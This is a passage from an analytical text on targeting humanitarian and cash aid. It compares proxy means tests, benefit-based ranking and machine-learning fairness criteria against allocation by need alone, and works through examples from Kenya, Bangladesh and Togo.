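| Philippines, Pantawid | 23% | 77% | 48% |
| Kenya, Hunger Safety Net Programme | 20% | 80% | 69% |
| Peru, Juntos | 16% | 84% | 46% |
| Pakistan, Benazir Income Support Programme | 8% | 92% | 73% |
| Guatemala, Mi Bono Seguro | 7% | 93% | 96% |

Uruguay's error was far lower than Peru's because Uruguay had more places. Both schemes removed a little under half of the error that a lottery would have made. Kidd and Athias stress that higher coverage goes with lower error, but much of that pattern is arithmetic and would appear with random selection too. They also call Kenya's programme little better than a lottery, which is slightly harsh, since it reached 31% of its intended recipients and a lottery would have reached 20%. The description is fair for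 Guatemala, and perhaps even generous.

They conclude that governments should abandon proxy means tests and give benefits to everyone in a broad category, such as all children or all old people. They also argue that "the poor" are not a fixed group, because incomes rise and fall so much that a household's rank can change dramatically within a year or two.

The World Bank, which has promoted proxy means tests, defends targeting in *A New Look at Old Dilemmas* (2022), arguing that a given budget reduces poverty more when poorer households come first. It does not claim that one method suits every country, and it expects better data to matter more than more sophisticated models. *Measurement and Interpretation*, part of the Bank's book on the subject, objects that critics give equal weight to every targeting error. Mix-ups between households at the 19th and 21st percentiles hardly matter, and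 they are far more common than mix-ups between the 5th and the 60th. The book also identifies small budgets as a cause of exclusion. In Ethiopia, for example, 34% of people were poor, but social assistance covered only 8%.

The complaint about counting is justified, but it would be a good defence of proxy means tests only if most of their mistakes fell close to the cut-off. Many don't, because half of the variation is unexplained. The widow with the metal roof, for example, was 35% below the line. The point about budgets does not apply to Kidd and Athias's main figures, because they had already reduced the intended group to fit each scheme's size. The Bank's book makes a stronger point when it warns that general household surveys may include few recipients of a small programme, which makes an estimate for a scheme like Ghana's, with 1% coverage, very uncertain.

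The remaining dispute is partly moral. Suppose an agency has $100,000 for a district of 1,000 households, of which 200 are very poor. If it pays everyone, each household gets $100, and the very poor receive $20,000 between them. If it uses a proxy means test to choose 200 households and the test misses half of the very poor, each chosen household gets $500. The very poor then receive $50,000, but 100 of their households get nothing. Someone who cares most about total relief for the very poor will choose the test, while someone who cares most that each of those households gets something will pay everyone. The choice may be easier in a famine, because $100 worth of food per household may be too little to keep anyone alive.

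### What happened when researchers measured benefit

All these methods try to find the worst-off. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the worst-off are also the people whom aid helps most. The researchers studied a cash programme in Siaya County, a poor rural area of western Kenya, run by GiveDirectly, a charity that Niehaus co-founded. They picked villages at random from a group of 653, and GiveDirectly offered every family with a thatched roof in those villages about $1,000, or nine months of typical household spending. Families in the remaining villages got nothing, so the researchers could estimate what would have happened to recipients without the money.

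The researchers used 16 traits of the kind found in proxy means tests, such as household size, assets and employment, to predict how poor each of 4,749 eligible households would be without the transfer, averaged over nearly two years, and how much the transfer would raise its consumption, assets or income. They used a generalized random forest, a method that averages many decision trees dividing households by their traits and is designed to find groups that respond differently to a treatment. They trained it on four-fifths of the households and classified the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth so that no household's own results affected its classification. They then marked the half of the sample predicted to be most deprived and the half predicted to gain most, and a household could be in both groups.

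Without the transfer, consumption per person was 45% lower in the most deprived half than in the half that gained most. But the transfer raised household consumption by 64% more in the half that gained most. Household size was by far the strongest predictor of both poverty and gain. Larger households tended to be better off per person and to gain more from the transfer, perhaps because they could spare someone to try riskier, more profitable work. Households headed by middle-aged adults were more often among the big gainers, and those headed by the young or the old were more often deprived.

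To weigh poverty against gain, the researchers imagined a planner who values an extra dollar less the richer its recipient is. Across a wide range of strengths for this preference, they found many plausible values at which the planner would rather give only to the half of households that gained most than only to the most deprived half. Even with the strongest preference tested, a planner free to pick any households gave 64% of the places to households outside the most deprived half if the goal was consumption, and 41% if it was income. In the later journal version, *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) still conclude that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

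The finding is less clear for hunger. On an index of food security, which includes measures such as days with skipped meals, the poorest half of households gained as much as the half that the model predicted would gain most. The researchers suspect there is a trade-off that the index doesn't capture, because it doesn't rise with family size. On total household food consumption, the half predicted to gain most gained roughly twice as much as the poorest half. Their explanation is reasonable, since a transfer that feeds seven people relieves more hunger than one that feeds two. But every household received the same sum regardless of its size, so an agency that paid per person might find a smaller conflict between need and benefit, or none.

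The answer also depends on which benefit one measures. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the targeting study, reports from a large Kenyan experiment that cash may be a cost-effective way to prevent infant and child deaths, although mortality largely returned to its earlier level once the transfers ended. Semafor's *Cash transfers reduced infant mortality in Kenya, study says* (2025) reports that infant deaths fell by 48% and that women worked about half as many hours in the last months of pregnancy. A model that ranks households by their gain in income would rank a pregnant woman's household lower because of those lost hours.

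### The argument for aiding those who gain most

The case for ranking by benefit rests on four premises.

1. Aid exists to make people's lives go better.
2. The same aid improves some lives more than others, and an agency can predict which.
3. An improvement in one person's life matters as much as an equal improvement in anyone else's.
4. An agency without enough for everyone should bring about the greatest total improvement.

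If all four are true, an agency should pass over a very poor household whenever a less poor one would gain more. "Gain" here means improvement in a person's life, so a dollar will often do more for the very poor, but the Kenyan study suggests it won't always.

A defender of "need alone" can object to each premise. Humanitarian aid exists to relieve suffering, which is a narrower purpose than making lives go better, and giving a second cow to a family that already eats well doesn't relieve suffering. As for prediction, the Kenyan study used a randomized trial across hundreds of villages, which almost no agency has in an emergency. When the researchers applied ordinary regression to the same data, the gain it predicted for the households it selected was more than double the real one. They also cite a study of a cash programme in Niger that found no trade-off between need and benefit. An agency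 that ranks by expected benefit without good causal evidence may be passing over the poorest for gains that don't exist.

The objection to counting equal improvements equally is harder to answer. In Siaya, widows and households with few working-age adults gained less from the money. Haushofer and colleagues warn that groups who face discrimination may often be unable to use aid as effectively as favoured groups, so targeting by benefit would deepen existing inequalities. A woman whom lenders and traders refuse to deal with gains less from $1,000, and a ranking by benefit would then exclude her from aid as well. Nowak similarly fears that software based on "cold cost-effectiveness" will pass over the most vulnerable as not worth helping. Haushofer and colleagues suggest a portfolio, in which cash goes to those who can make the most of it while other programmes remove the barriers that hold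 back the most deprived. That would be a good answer if the other programmes existed, but when budgets are falling, they may be promised and never funded while the cash still goes to people who are better off.

The two sides disagree mainly about the last premise. On the "need alone" view, each person has a claim on the agency that grows with the severity of their suffering, and a large benefit to someone else does not meet that claim. This view is hard to accept in extreme cases, because it would require an agency to spend its last supplies on a tiny comfort for the worst-off person even when the same supplies could save someone slightly better off from ruin.

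Defining need more carefully removes part of the difficulty. A person needs a particular kind of aid only if it can relieve the harm they face. Someone who will die whatever the surgeons do needs pain relief and company, but doesn't need the last unit of blood. An agency can therefore rank by need only the people whom the aid would help. This definition also settles most of the question of survival chances in triage. If two patients will both die without the only ventilator, their need is equal, so a doctor may give it to the one with an 80% chance of survival over the one with 40% without putting lesser need first. If one patient faces death and the other a lasting limp, the first should get the treatment even if it is less likely to work, provided it has a real chance of working. The doctor has to judge these chances from the patient's condition, because using the average survival rate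 for disabled people would discriminate by disability, which impartiality forbids.

Slim goes further, proposing seven criteria for choosing whom to help when urgent needs exceed all possible aid. He acknowledges that some of them breach impartiality as people now understand it. His criteria include urgency and severity of suffering, which are already part of impartiality, and future needs, which are discussed above. He would also let agencies consider feasibility, including the cost per person. If helping someone in one place costs three times as much as in another, the same money can relieve three people of equally bad suffering instead of one. Choosing the cheaper place seems compatible with allocating aid by need alone when needs are equal, but not when the people who are cheaper to help are also less hungry, as people near a good road often are.

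Another of Slim's criteria is whether somebody else can help. This is sound if the other party actually does help. If Kenya's government is feeding drought victims, their remaining need is smaller and a foreign donor can help people elsewhere. But Slim would also let agencies leave countries whose rulers could help and choose not to, and he would give low priority to needs in Afghanistan because aid might strengthen the Taliban. Hungry people would then get less help because of the conduct of a government they may have had no part in choosing. An agency can have good reasons to leave, for example if officials steal most of the food, but those reasons concern whether aid arrives and don't reduce anyone's need.

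Slim also thinks physical closeness and social bonds can justify priority for neighbours, allies and fellow citizens. That may be a fair account of what a government owes its own people, but it is a poor rule for an agency that promises to make no distinction of nationality, because who gets food would depend on which nations are friends. Slim's final criterion, a balance between public help and people's own efforts, is more about what agencies should fund, such as wells and warning systems, than about whom they should help first.

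### How much extra weight the worst-off should get

Economists use utility curves to describe the range of compromises between ranking by benefit and ranking by need. A utility curve gives the value of each level of consumption. If it is a straight line, every extra dollar counts the same. If it flattens as consumption rises, a dollar counts for more when it goes to someone who has less, and the more sharply the curve flattens, the greater the priority for the poor.

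One parcel of aid can go to either of two people, A or B. A lives on $1.00 a day and would rise to $1.50 with the parcel. B lives on $1.50 a day and would rise to $2.50, perhaps because B owns land and could plant the seeds in the parcel. The table shows the value of each gain, where c is daily consumption.

| Value of consumption | A's gain | B's gain | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (a straight line) | 0.50 | 1.00 | B |
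| Logarithm of c | 0.41 | 0.51 | B |
| −1/c | 0.33 | 0.27 | A |

The logarithm already favours the poor. It gives a dollar twice the value when the recipient has half as much, and B still wins, because consumption rises by 67% for B and by 50% for A. With −1/c, halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable, and the order reverses. (In the usual family of curves, where the logarithm has a curvature of 1 and −1/c a curvature of 2, the switch comes at about 1.5.)

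The facts about A and B are the same in every row. No survey, trial or model could show that the third curve is right and the second wrong, because the choice between them is a judgement about how much one person's suffering should count against another's gain. Haushofer and colleagues based their range of curves partly on choices people made between gambles in a Nairobi laboratory. Such experiments measure how much risk people will take with their own money, not how much they think a hungry stranger should lose so that a less hungry one can gain more. The researchers accept that a planner may care more about equality than those choices imply.

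Even a sharply bent curve differs from need alone. With −1/c, B would come first again if the parcel raised B above $3.00 a day. Under need alone, A comes first however much B would gain, as long as the parcel does A some real good. The Red Cross principle of impartiality is closer to need alone, since its wording refers to the most urgent distress and never to the greatest return. An agency that prefers a curve may have a defensible policy, but it should publish the curve and say that it can rank a person in greater need below someone in less need. If the curve appears only in a program's settings, a programmer will have made the moral choice, and the people at the bottom of the list will have no way of knowing.

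### Ties and lotteries

Need alone can't rank people whose needs are equal, and equal needs are more common than rankings make them appear. A proxy means test might predict that one household lives on $1.99 a day and another on $2.01. With errors as large as those in the example above, the two-cent difference means almost nothing, so the program should report the households as tied. A cut-off at $2.00 would instead give aid only to the first household.

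An agency can sort people into broad bands of need and rank the bands instead of the individuals. Suppose it has 100 places. Sixty households are plainly in the worst condition, another 80 are somewhat better off and too alike to separate, and the rest are clearly better off than those 80. The agency should take all 60 and then draw lots for the remaining 40 places, so that each of the 80 has the same one-in-two chance.

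A lottery treats people with equal claims equally when the thing they need can't be divided. It prevents officials from favouring their relatives and spares them from inventing a reason why one of two equally hungry families deserves less. It also lets an agency find out whether the aid worked by making a fair comparison between those who won and those who lost, much as the researchers did in Siaya.

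Expected benefit could break ties instead, which would never put a person in lesser need ahead of one in greater need. It is the better choice when the difference in benefit is large and well established, as with the two patients and the ventilator. A lottery is fairer for cash or food, because predictions of benefit are usually much weaker there and would tend to count against the same people every time, such as widows and the old.

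Some people find it insulting to decide by lottery whether a child gets dinner, and they are right to object if the agency could have learned more with an extra visit. Drawing lots between Amina and Bashir would be lazy, since anyone who asks can find out that Bashir has a sick child. The bands must therefore reflect only what an agency can't find out in time.

Kidd and Athias report that many people who go through a proxy means test already regard it as a lottery. A real lottery would be better for them in one respect. Governments often keep the scores in a registry that several programmes share, so a household with a misleading score can be excluded from all of them, year after year. If three programmes each held a separate draw at even odds, the widow with the metal roof would have a one-in-eight chance of getting nothing, whereas her score would exclude her from all three.

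## Machine-learning fairness criteria compared with need alone

A score can be wrong about a single household, like the widow's, or wrong in the same direction about a whole group. Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied group errors and have proposed many criteria for judging whether an algorithm is fair. These criteria come largely from work on lending, hiring and criminal courts, and some conflict with giving aid by need alone.

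Take again the town of 1,000 households, where 300 are in severe need and an agency has aid for 300. Suppose the town has two groups. Group A has 600 households, of which 240 (40%) are in severe need, and Group B has 400, of which 60 (15%) are in severe need. The table applies eight criteria to this town. P stands for probability and "need" for severe need, so P(aid given need, A) is the probability that a Group A household in severe need receives aid.

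| Criterion | Formula | Under impartiality |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness to group | Decision for (x, A) = decision for (x, B), where x is everything else on file | Permitted, unless it distorts the measurement of need |
| Demographic parity | P(aid given A) = P(aid given B) | Forbidden as a target when the groups differ in need |
| Need-adjusted parity | P(A given aid) = P(A given need) | Permitted as a check on totals |
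| Equal recall | P(aid given need, A) = P(aid given need, B) | Permitted, but not at the price of reaching fewer people in need |
| Equalized odds | Equal recall, and P(aid given no need, A) = P(aid given no need, B) | Permitted, not required |
| Calibration | P(need given score s, A) = P(need given score s, B), for every s | Required, but far from sufficient |
| Individual fairness | Gap between P(aid for i) and P(aid for j) ≤ d(i, j), the distance between i and j | Required for people in equal need |
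| Counterfactual fairness | P(aid for i, had i been in A) = P(aid for i, had i been in B) | Forbidden when membership of a group causes need |

### Equal shares and shares matched to need

Under demographic parity, each group receives aid at the same rate. With 300 places for 1,000 households, the rate is 30%, so A gets 180 places and B gets 120. Suppose the agency knows exactly which households are in severe need and serves them first within each group. A has 240 such households but only 180 places, so a quarter of them, 60 households, get nothing. B has only 60, so the quota forces the agency to give B's other 60 places to households that are not in severe need.

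*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises the same objection for loans. If groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor of repayment. Demographic parity also doesn't guarantee fairness within a group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a firm that meets its quota by deliberately picking unqualified members of a minority so that it can later point to their failure. An aid official could similarly fill B's 120 places with B's richest families.

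Equal rates make sense in two situations. An agency that knows nothing about either group's needs is like Pictet's hurried passer-by, and can reasonably start with equal rates. An agency may also accept them to prevent violence between groups, but this compromises impartiality, and the agency should record that 60 families in A went without aid as a result.

Need-adjusted parity gives A 240 places and B 60, the same split that a perfect ranking would produce here. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) uses this criterion to audit Togo's programme, but calls it demographic parity. If A got only 200 places, the allocation would fail the criterion, and at least 40 of A's households in severe need would go without, whoever was chosen. Passing shows much less, because an official could give all 240 places to households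 among the 360 in A that are not in severe need.

### Why equal error rates conflict with equal precision

Equal recall requires the agency's method to reach the same share of needy households in each group. Hardt and colleagues call it equal opportunity because, in lending, it means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. If the method has 60% recall in both groups, it reaches 144 of the 240 needy households in A and 36 of the 60 in B, or 180 in all, as in the town's original table of errors.

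Equalized odds also requires the *false positive rate*, the share of households not in need that receive aid anyway, to match between groups. (The inclusion error has the same numerator, but it is a share of the places, not of the households not in need.) An agency might want equal precision as well, so that a place given to one group is as likely to go to a household in need as a place given to the other. It usually can't have both equalized odds and equal precision.

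Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the conflict from simple counting. Let p be the share of a group in need, PPV the precision, FNR the exclusion error and FPR the false positive rate. In a group of N households, pN are in need and the method reaches pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each of those, it also aids (1 − PPV)/PPV households that are not in need. Dividing the number of those households by all (1 − p)N that are not in need gives

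FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With a precision of 0.6 and an exclusion error of 0.4 in both groups, the false positive rates are:

- Group A: 0.40/0.60 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.60 = 27%, or 96 of 360 households
- Group B: 0.15/0.85 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.60 = 7%, or 24 of 340 households

The two lines differ only in p. If a method selects some households in need and some that aren't, groups with different levels of need can't have the same precision, exclusion error and false positive rate all at once.

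Chouldechova was explaining a dispute about COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the Florida county the data came from, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because those rates differed, a score whose high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups had to have error rates that differed between them.

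### Which errors matter when aid is short

A false positive in a court can mean a longer sentence for someone who would have committed no further crime, while in an aid programme it means food for a family that could have managed without it. Chouldechova notes that a high score sometimes brings a benefit, but limits the analysis of harm to cases where it brings a penalty. In the town, a false positive harms the needy neighbour who would otherwise have had the place in the programme.

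Impartiality does not require equalized odds. Equal false positive rates would not help that neighbour. To equalize them while still reaching the same 180 needy households, the agency would have to move about 34 places from better-off households in A to better-off households in B. Precision would become 70% in A and 38% in B, and no household in severe need would gain or lose a place. The change could even make the allocation worse, since a family just above the line in the poorer group may well be hungrier than one just above it in the richer group.

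Exclusion errors matter most, and a tight budget raises them even when the ranking stays the same. When Nowak tested a model on a 2016 survey of households in Kismayo, Somalia, the ranking left out 18% of the households with low food consumption scores if there was enough aid for that many households, and 75% if there was aid for only 15% of all households.

Shortage also complicates comparisons between groups. Suppose the town's agency has only 150 places, and 140 of the 150 worst-off households are in A and 10 are in B. Giving aid to those households is impartial, yet recall is 58% in A and 17% in B. The allocation also fails need-adjusted parity, which would assign 120 places to A and 30 to B. The agency can avoid these misleading results by lowering the threshold for need so that only the 150 worst-off households qualify. A perfect ranking then passes both tests, so any gap comes from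 the method.

Even then, recall counts every missed household equally, as any error rate does. The method with 60% recall misses 96 needy households in A and 24 in B. If B's 24 are the hungriest in town, recall is still equal in A and B, even though the method missed the households that should have ranked first.

Aid workers can use the same numbers to decide where to look for missed households. Of the 360 households in A without aid, 27% are in severe need, compared with 7% of the 340 in B. A visit to a random household without aid is therefore nearly four times as likely to find severe need in A as in B. DuBois's advice to let identity guide where aid workers look first fits this case well.

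### What a score must mean

An agency that ranks everyone on one list needs scores that are comparable across groups. If a score of 0.50 meant a 60% chance of severe need in group A but a 30% chance in group B, a family in B scoring 0.55 would come before a family in A scoring 0.50 that was much more likely to be in severe need. Calibration rules this out, so impartiality requires it of any score used to rank two groups together, though the scores needn't be true probabilities. It is enough that equal scores mean equal chances of need in both groups and higher scores mean higher chances.

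Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version, in which 40% of the people who score 0.4 are in need. They prove that such a score can meet two further conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates of need. The average score among people in need must be the same in both groups, and so must the average among people not in need.

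The town shows why. Let y be the average score of needy households and x the average score of the others, with both averages the same in A and B. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of households in need:

- Group A: 360x + 240y = 240, so 1.5x + y = 1
- Group B: 340x + 60y = 60, so 5.67x + y = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 4.17x = 0, so x is 0 and y is 1. Every needy household therefore scores 1 and every other household scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the groups are nearly equally needy. They conclude that people can criticize almost any score as biased on natural grounds, whether a human or an algorithm produced it.

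For aid, calibration is the condition to keep, but it is a weak safeguard. Suppose an agency gives every household in A a score of 0.40 and every household in B a score of 0.15, and these scores are perfectly calibrated. All 300 places then go to A, where the agency has to draw lots because it can't tell households apart. It reaches about 120 of A's needy families and none of B's. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) compares this kind of scoring to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank that ignores income and credit history and scores people only by neighbourhood can be calibrated and still shut out creditworthy minorities. A designer who leaves out facts that distinguish households can cause the same exclusion through carelessness or malice.

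### One cut-off for everybody

As an alternative to most of the formal criteria, Corbett-Davies and Goel favour estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same cut-off to everyone. If need replaces risk, this is close to prioritizing by need alone. But it has an awkward consequence, which is easy to see with a cruder score.

Suppose a model can only score households as high or low. In both groups, a high score means a 77% chance of severe need and a low score means a 10% chance.

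| | High score | In need among them | Low score | In need among them | Recall if all high scorers get aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 270 | 207 | 330 | 33 | 86% |
| Group B | 30 | 23 | 370 | 37 | 38% |

The model is calibrated and the agency applies one cut-off, but a needy family in B is less than half as likely to get aid as a needy family in A. Families in severe need in B have a real complaint, because their need is as great as that of the families who got aid. In the recorded data, most of these families in B look like their better-off neighbours.

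To equalize recall at 55% in both groups, the agency would have to move about 99 places from high scorers in A to low scorers in B, of whom only one in ten is in severe need. About 76 needy families in A would lose aid and 10 in B would gain it, so the total number of needy families reached would fall from 230 to 164. Impartiality is no reason to accept such a large loss for the sake of equal rates.

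It does give the agency a reason to find B's 37 missing families. Hardt and colleagues argue for equal opportunity partly because it shifts the burden of bad prediction from the disadvantaged group to the institution, which can respond by collecting better data. A calibrated score does not justify ignoring a gap of 86% to 38%, so the agency should spend some of its budget on visits to low scorers in B, or on a question that separates the needy from the rest there.

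### Comparing individuals

Dwork and colleagues limit how differently any two people may be treated. Someone first defines a distance between them, from 0 if they are alike for the purpose at hand to 1 if they are completely different. Their chances of selection may then differ by no more than that distance. If distance means difference in need, two families with needs of 0.60 and 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 may differ by at most one percentage point in their chance of aid. A sharp cut-off between them breaks the rule because one family is certain to get aid and the other is certain to get none.

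Individual fairness supports drawing lots among families whose needs an agency can't tell apart. But the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A, so the criterion doesn't settle who should come first. Giving all 1,000 households a 30% chance satisfies it, and so would slightly favouring the less needy. The priority check settles the order, but it can conflict with individual fairness. If the difference between 0.60 and 0.61 is real and known, the priority check puts the needier family first for certain, while individual fairness requires similar chances for both. The two principles agree fully only about people in equal need, who must have equal chances.

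The hardest part of applying the criterion is defining the distance. Dwork and colleagues want the definition to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organization might provide it. For aid, the definition would have to be based on need, and the distance between Amina and Bashir would depend on which of the five meanings of need was used.

Counterfactual fairness also concerns individuals, but it compares a person with an imagined version of themselves. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair if the person would have received the same one as a member of another group. To test this, an analyst needs a causal model of how group membership affects schooling, work and income, and must let these change along with the membership. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, describes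 the criterion as holding all other attributes constant. Holding them constant is a different and easier test, closer to the swap tests that auditors run on language models.

Suppose group A is poorer than group B because local employers refuse to hire its members. A father in A has no work and his children are hungry. If he had belonged to B, he would have had a job and they would have eaten. A counterfactually fair program has to treat him the same way in both cases, so it can't count his children's hunger in his favour. Kusner and colleagues accept that where group membership causes an outcome, even a decision based on the true outcome is unfair by their definition. This is attractive for loans because it stops a bank from punishing people for defaults that discrimination caused. But people have a claim to aid because they need it, so a program that ignored need caused by discrimination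 would deny food to the people discriminated against.

Counterfactual fairness can also lead back to equal shares. If luck, health and other background factors are distributed alike in both groups, a score based only on those factors will be too, and A gets 180 places and B 120. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that the two criteria are nearly equivalent in general. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that counterfactual fairness is a causal claim about individuals, while demographic parity is a statistical claim about groups. Silva shows that for any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, some causal model fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually unfair. Silva, who helped devise counterfactual fairness, is right that equal shares don't prove a predictor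 is counterfactually fair. But families in A still lose out if counterfactual fairness produces equal shares.

Kusner and colleagues mention variants that block only some of the routes by which group membership affects the decision. A variant that let membership affect rank only through need would come very close to the non-discrimination check.

### Why deleting the group label is not enough

The simplest precaution is to remove ethnicity, nationality or sex from the data. Researchers call this blindness, anti-classification or fairness through unawareness. It stops a program from using the label directly, but other facts, which Hardt and colleagues call redundant encodings, often reveal it. In an aid registry these might include a district, a surname or the language of an interview, and a model trained on biased decisions can reproduce the bias through any of them.

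Deleting a label can also create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one race also like red cars but drive as safely as anyone else. The insurer overcharges them if it looks only at colour, but including race in the calculation can help it separate a preference for red cars from aggressive driving.

The same thing can happen with roofs. Suppose a charity once gave metal roofs to most families in A, rich and poor alike, while in B usually only better-off families have them.

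| | Households | In severe need |
|---|---|---|
| A, metal roof | 480 | 192 (40%) |
| A, thatched roof | 120 | 48 (40%) |
| B, metal roof | 300 | 15 (5%) |
| B, thatched roof | 100 | 45 (45%) |

A blind formula, which ignores group, can use only roof type. Overall, 42% of families with thatched roofs are in severe need, compared with 27% of those with metal roofs. The formula therefore selects all 220 thatched households, and the agency draws lots among the other 780 for the last 80 places, so a family in A with a metal roof has about a one-in-ten chance. A formula that includes group selects B's thatched households first and gives every family in A a one-in-three chance at the remaining 200 places. On average, it reaches 125 families in severe need, while the blind formula reaches 114.

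Real tools make similar corrections. Women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin therefore switched to separate tools for women and men. Similarly, the separate models that Gonzales Martinez and Cooray trained for clusters of Indonesian districts help because the same facts can mean different things in different places.

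The correction harms some people. In the roof example, the 15 needy families in B with metal roofs lose even their one-in-ten chance, because the formula estimates their need from that of better-off neighbours. An agency can reduce this harm by gathering facts about each household. The more it knows about what a family is eating, the less the group should affect the estimate, and if need were fully known, the group would add nothing. An agency may therefore use a group label to interpret evidence of need when it can't get better evidence in time. It may not award extra points for belonging to a group, or keep relying on the label because home visits are inconvenient.

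Auditors also need group labels, because they can't compare recall in A and B without knowing who belongs to which. These labels are sometimes missing, or too dangerous to record in a conflict. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) shows that auditors can instead use proxies for group membership to calculate an upper limit on certain fairness violations, including failures of calibration. A low limit is reassuring, but a high one may only mean that the proxy is poor.

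### A flood-aid model in Bangladesh

Yesmin and Akter (2025), in *Toward Equitable Recovery*, applied a fairness method to aid after the 2022 floods in Bangladesh, which affected 7.2 million people. Their model ranks upazilas (subdistricts) rather than households. They worried that aid tends to go to politically visible towns and that a model trained on past data would repeat the pattern.

A neural network, trained on data from 70 upazilas and tested on another 17, predicts economic damage in dollars from facts such as poverty, housing quality, flood depth and damaged roads. A second network learns to identify the district from the first network's internal representation of these facts. Training rewards the first network for predicting damage accurately and penalizes it when the second succeeds, so the representation gradually loses information about the district. The final priority score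 weights predicted damage at 60% and a vulnerability index, based on poverty, dependence on farming, housing and the extent of flooding, at 40%.

| | Ordinary model | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between districts in average predicted damage | $6.54 million | $3.82 million |
| Share of variation in damage explained | 81.1% | 78.4% |
| Average error, all test upazilas | $2.64 million | $2.89 million |
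| Average error, Haor region | $3.50 million | $2.89 million |
| Average error, elsewhere | $2.12 million | $2.89 million |

Yesmin and Akter present a 41.6% reduction in the gap in predicted damage between districts as a gain in fairness. Their measure of this gap, the statistical parity difference, would be zero if the model predicted the same average damage everywhere. But the flood did not hit every district equally. Sunamganj was 94% under water and suffered $159.6 million of the $405.5 million in total damage, so a model that can't distinguish it from a drier district has lost information about need. In the two-group town, correct scores average 0.40 in A and 0.15 in B. Cutting that gap by 41.6% would make the scores wrong in at least one group, and would probably understate hunger in A.

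The smaller gap therefore shows that the predictions became more even. It would also show that they became more impartial if the ordinary model had exaggerated the differences between districts, but Yesmin and Akter don't establish that. They say the ordinary model underestimated damage in the worst-hit districts, which would usually make its gap too small.

The errors by region are better evidence. The average error fell by 17% in the Haor, a low-lying wetland region that includes the worst-flooded districts, and by 30% in Sunamganj. Upazilas with poverty above 35% rose by about four places on average, and one in Sunamganj with $14.2 million in damage, well above the mean, rose from 14th to 6th. If the ordinary model had underrated these places, moving them up was a step towards ranking by need. Elsewhere the average error rose by 36%, which Yesmin and Akter describe as intentional redistribution.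 A flooded village outside the Haor does not benefit from having its damage estimated less accurately so that errors are more equal across regions.

They also report that 70.6% of the upazilas in the test (12 of 17) changed rank significantly, but a change of rank is not necessarily an improvement. With so few cases, two or three unusual upazilas could account for much of the result. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The regional errors are equal in the text, but a table shows a gap of $0.67 million between the regions. The reported mean damage of $8.14 million across 87 upazilas would add up to $708 million, far more than the stated total.

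The label is also a problem, because damage in dollars measures loss, not hunger. The vulnerability index partly corrects for this, but making the damage predictions more even between districts does not. A survey of what families in those 17 upazilas ate after the flood would have shown whether the 12 that changed rank moved in the right direction.

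## Togo: ranking people for cash by their phone records

The flood model in Bangladesh ranked subdistricts, and only in a test. In Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, a machine-learned score determined which individuals received money. The economists who built the ranking also published its errors, so readers can see who was left out and at which step.

### A lockdown and no list of the poor

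After the first COVID-19 cases appeared in Togo in March 2020, the government ordered lockdowns that stopped many people from working. On 8 April it launched Novissi ("solidarity" in Ewé), a programme of emergency cash payments. But officials had no social registry, the database of household traits that a proxy means test needs, and the last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. Visiting every household would have taken too long during a pandemic.

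They did have a voter registry, updated in late 2019, that recorded each voter's home area and occupation. Novissi therefore began with voters in and around the capital, Lomé, who had listed an informal occupation such as vendor, tailor or taxi driver. Voters dialled in from any mobile phone, answered a few questions and received the money on the phone. Women got $22.50 a month and men $20, for three months. About 510,000 people received payments in this phase.

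The occupation rule made sense for reaching people who had just lost their work, but it would have been a bad way to find people with low consumption. Aiken and colleagues, who designed the next phase, calculate that putting informal workers first in rural Togo would have reached only 22% of the poorest phone users, fewer than a random draw would have reached.

In the countryside, the government worked with GiveDirectly, the charity behind the Kenyan cash programme. It wanted to pay people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the smallest administrative units, giving priority to the poorest people there. The budget of about $4 million was enough for 29% of those who registered. J-PAL, a research network to which three of the economists belong, reports in *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* that the rural phase eventually enrolled more than 138,500 people.

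### How phone records became a ranking

Researchers had already trained a model on household surveys from neighbouring countries to estimate the wealth of each 2.4 by 2.4 kilometre square from satellite images. As a first step, Aiken and colleagues averaged these estimates within each canton, giving more weight to squares where more people live, and picked the 100 cantons with the lowest averages. The correlation between these averages and consumption in a household survey was 0.57, so they probably left out some cantons that were poorer than ones they picked.

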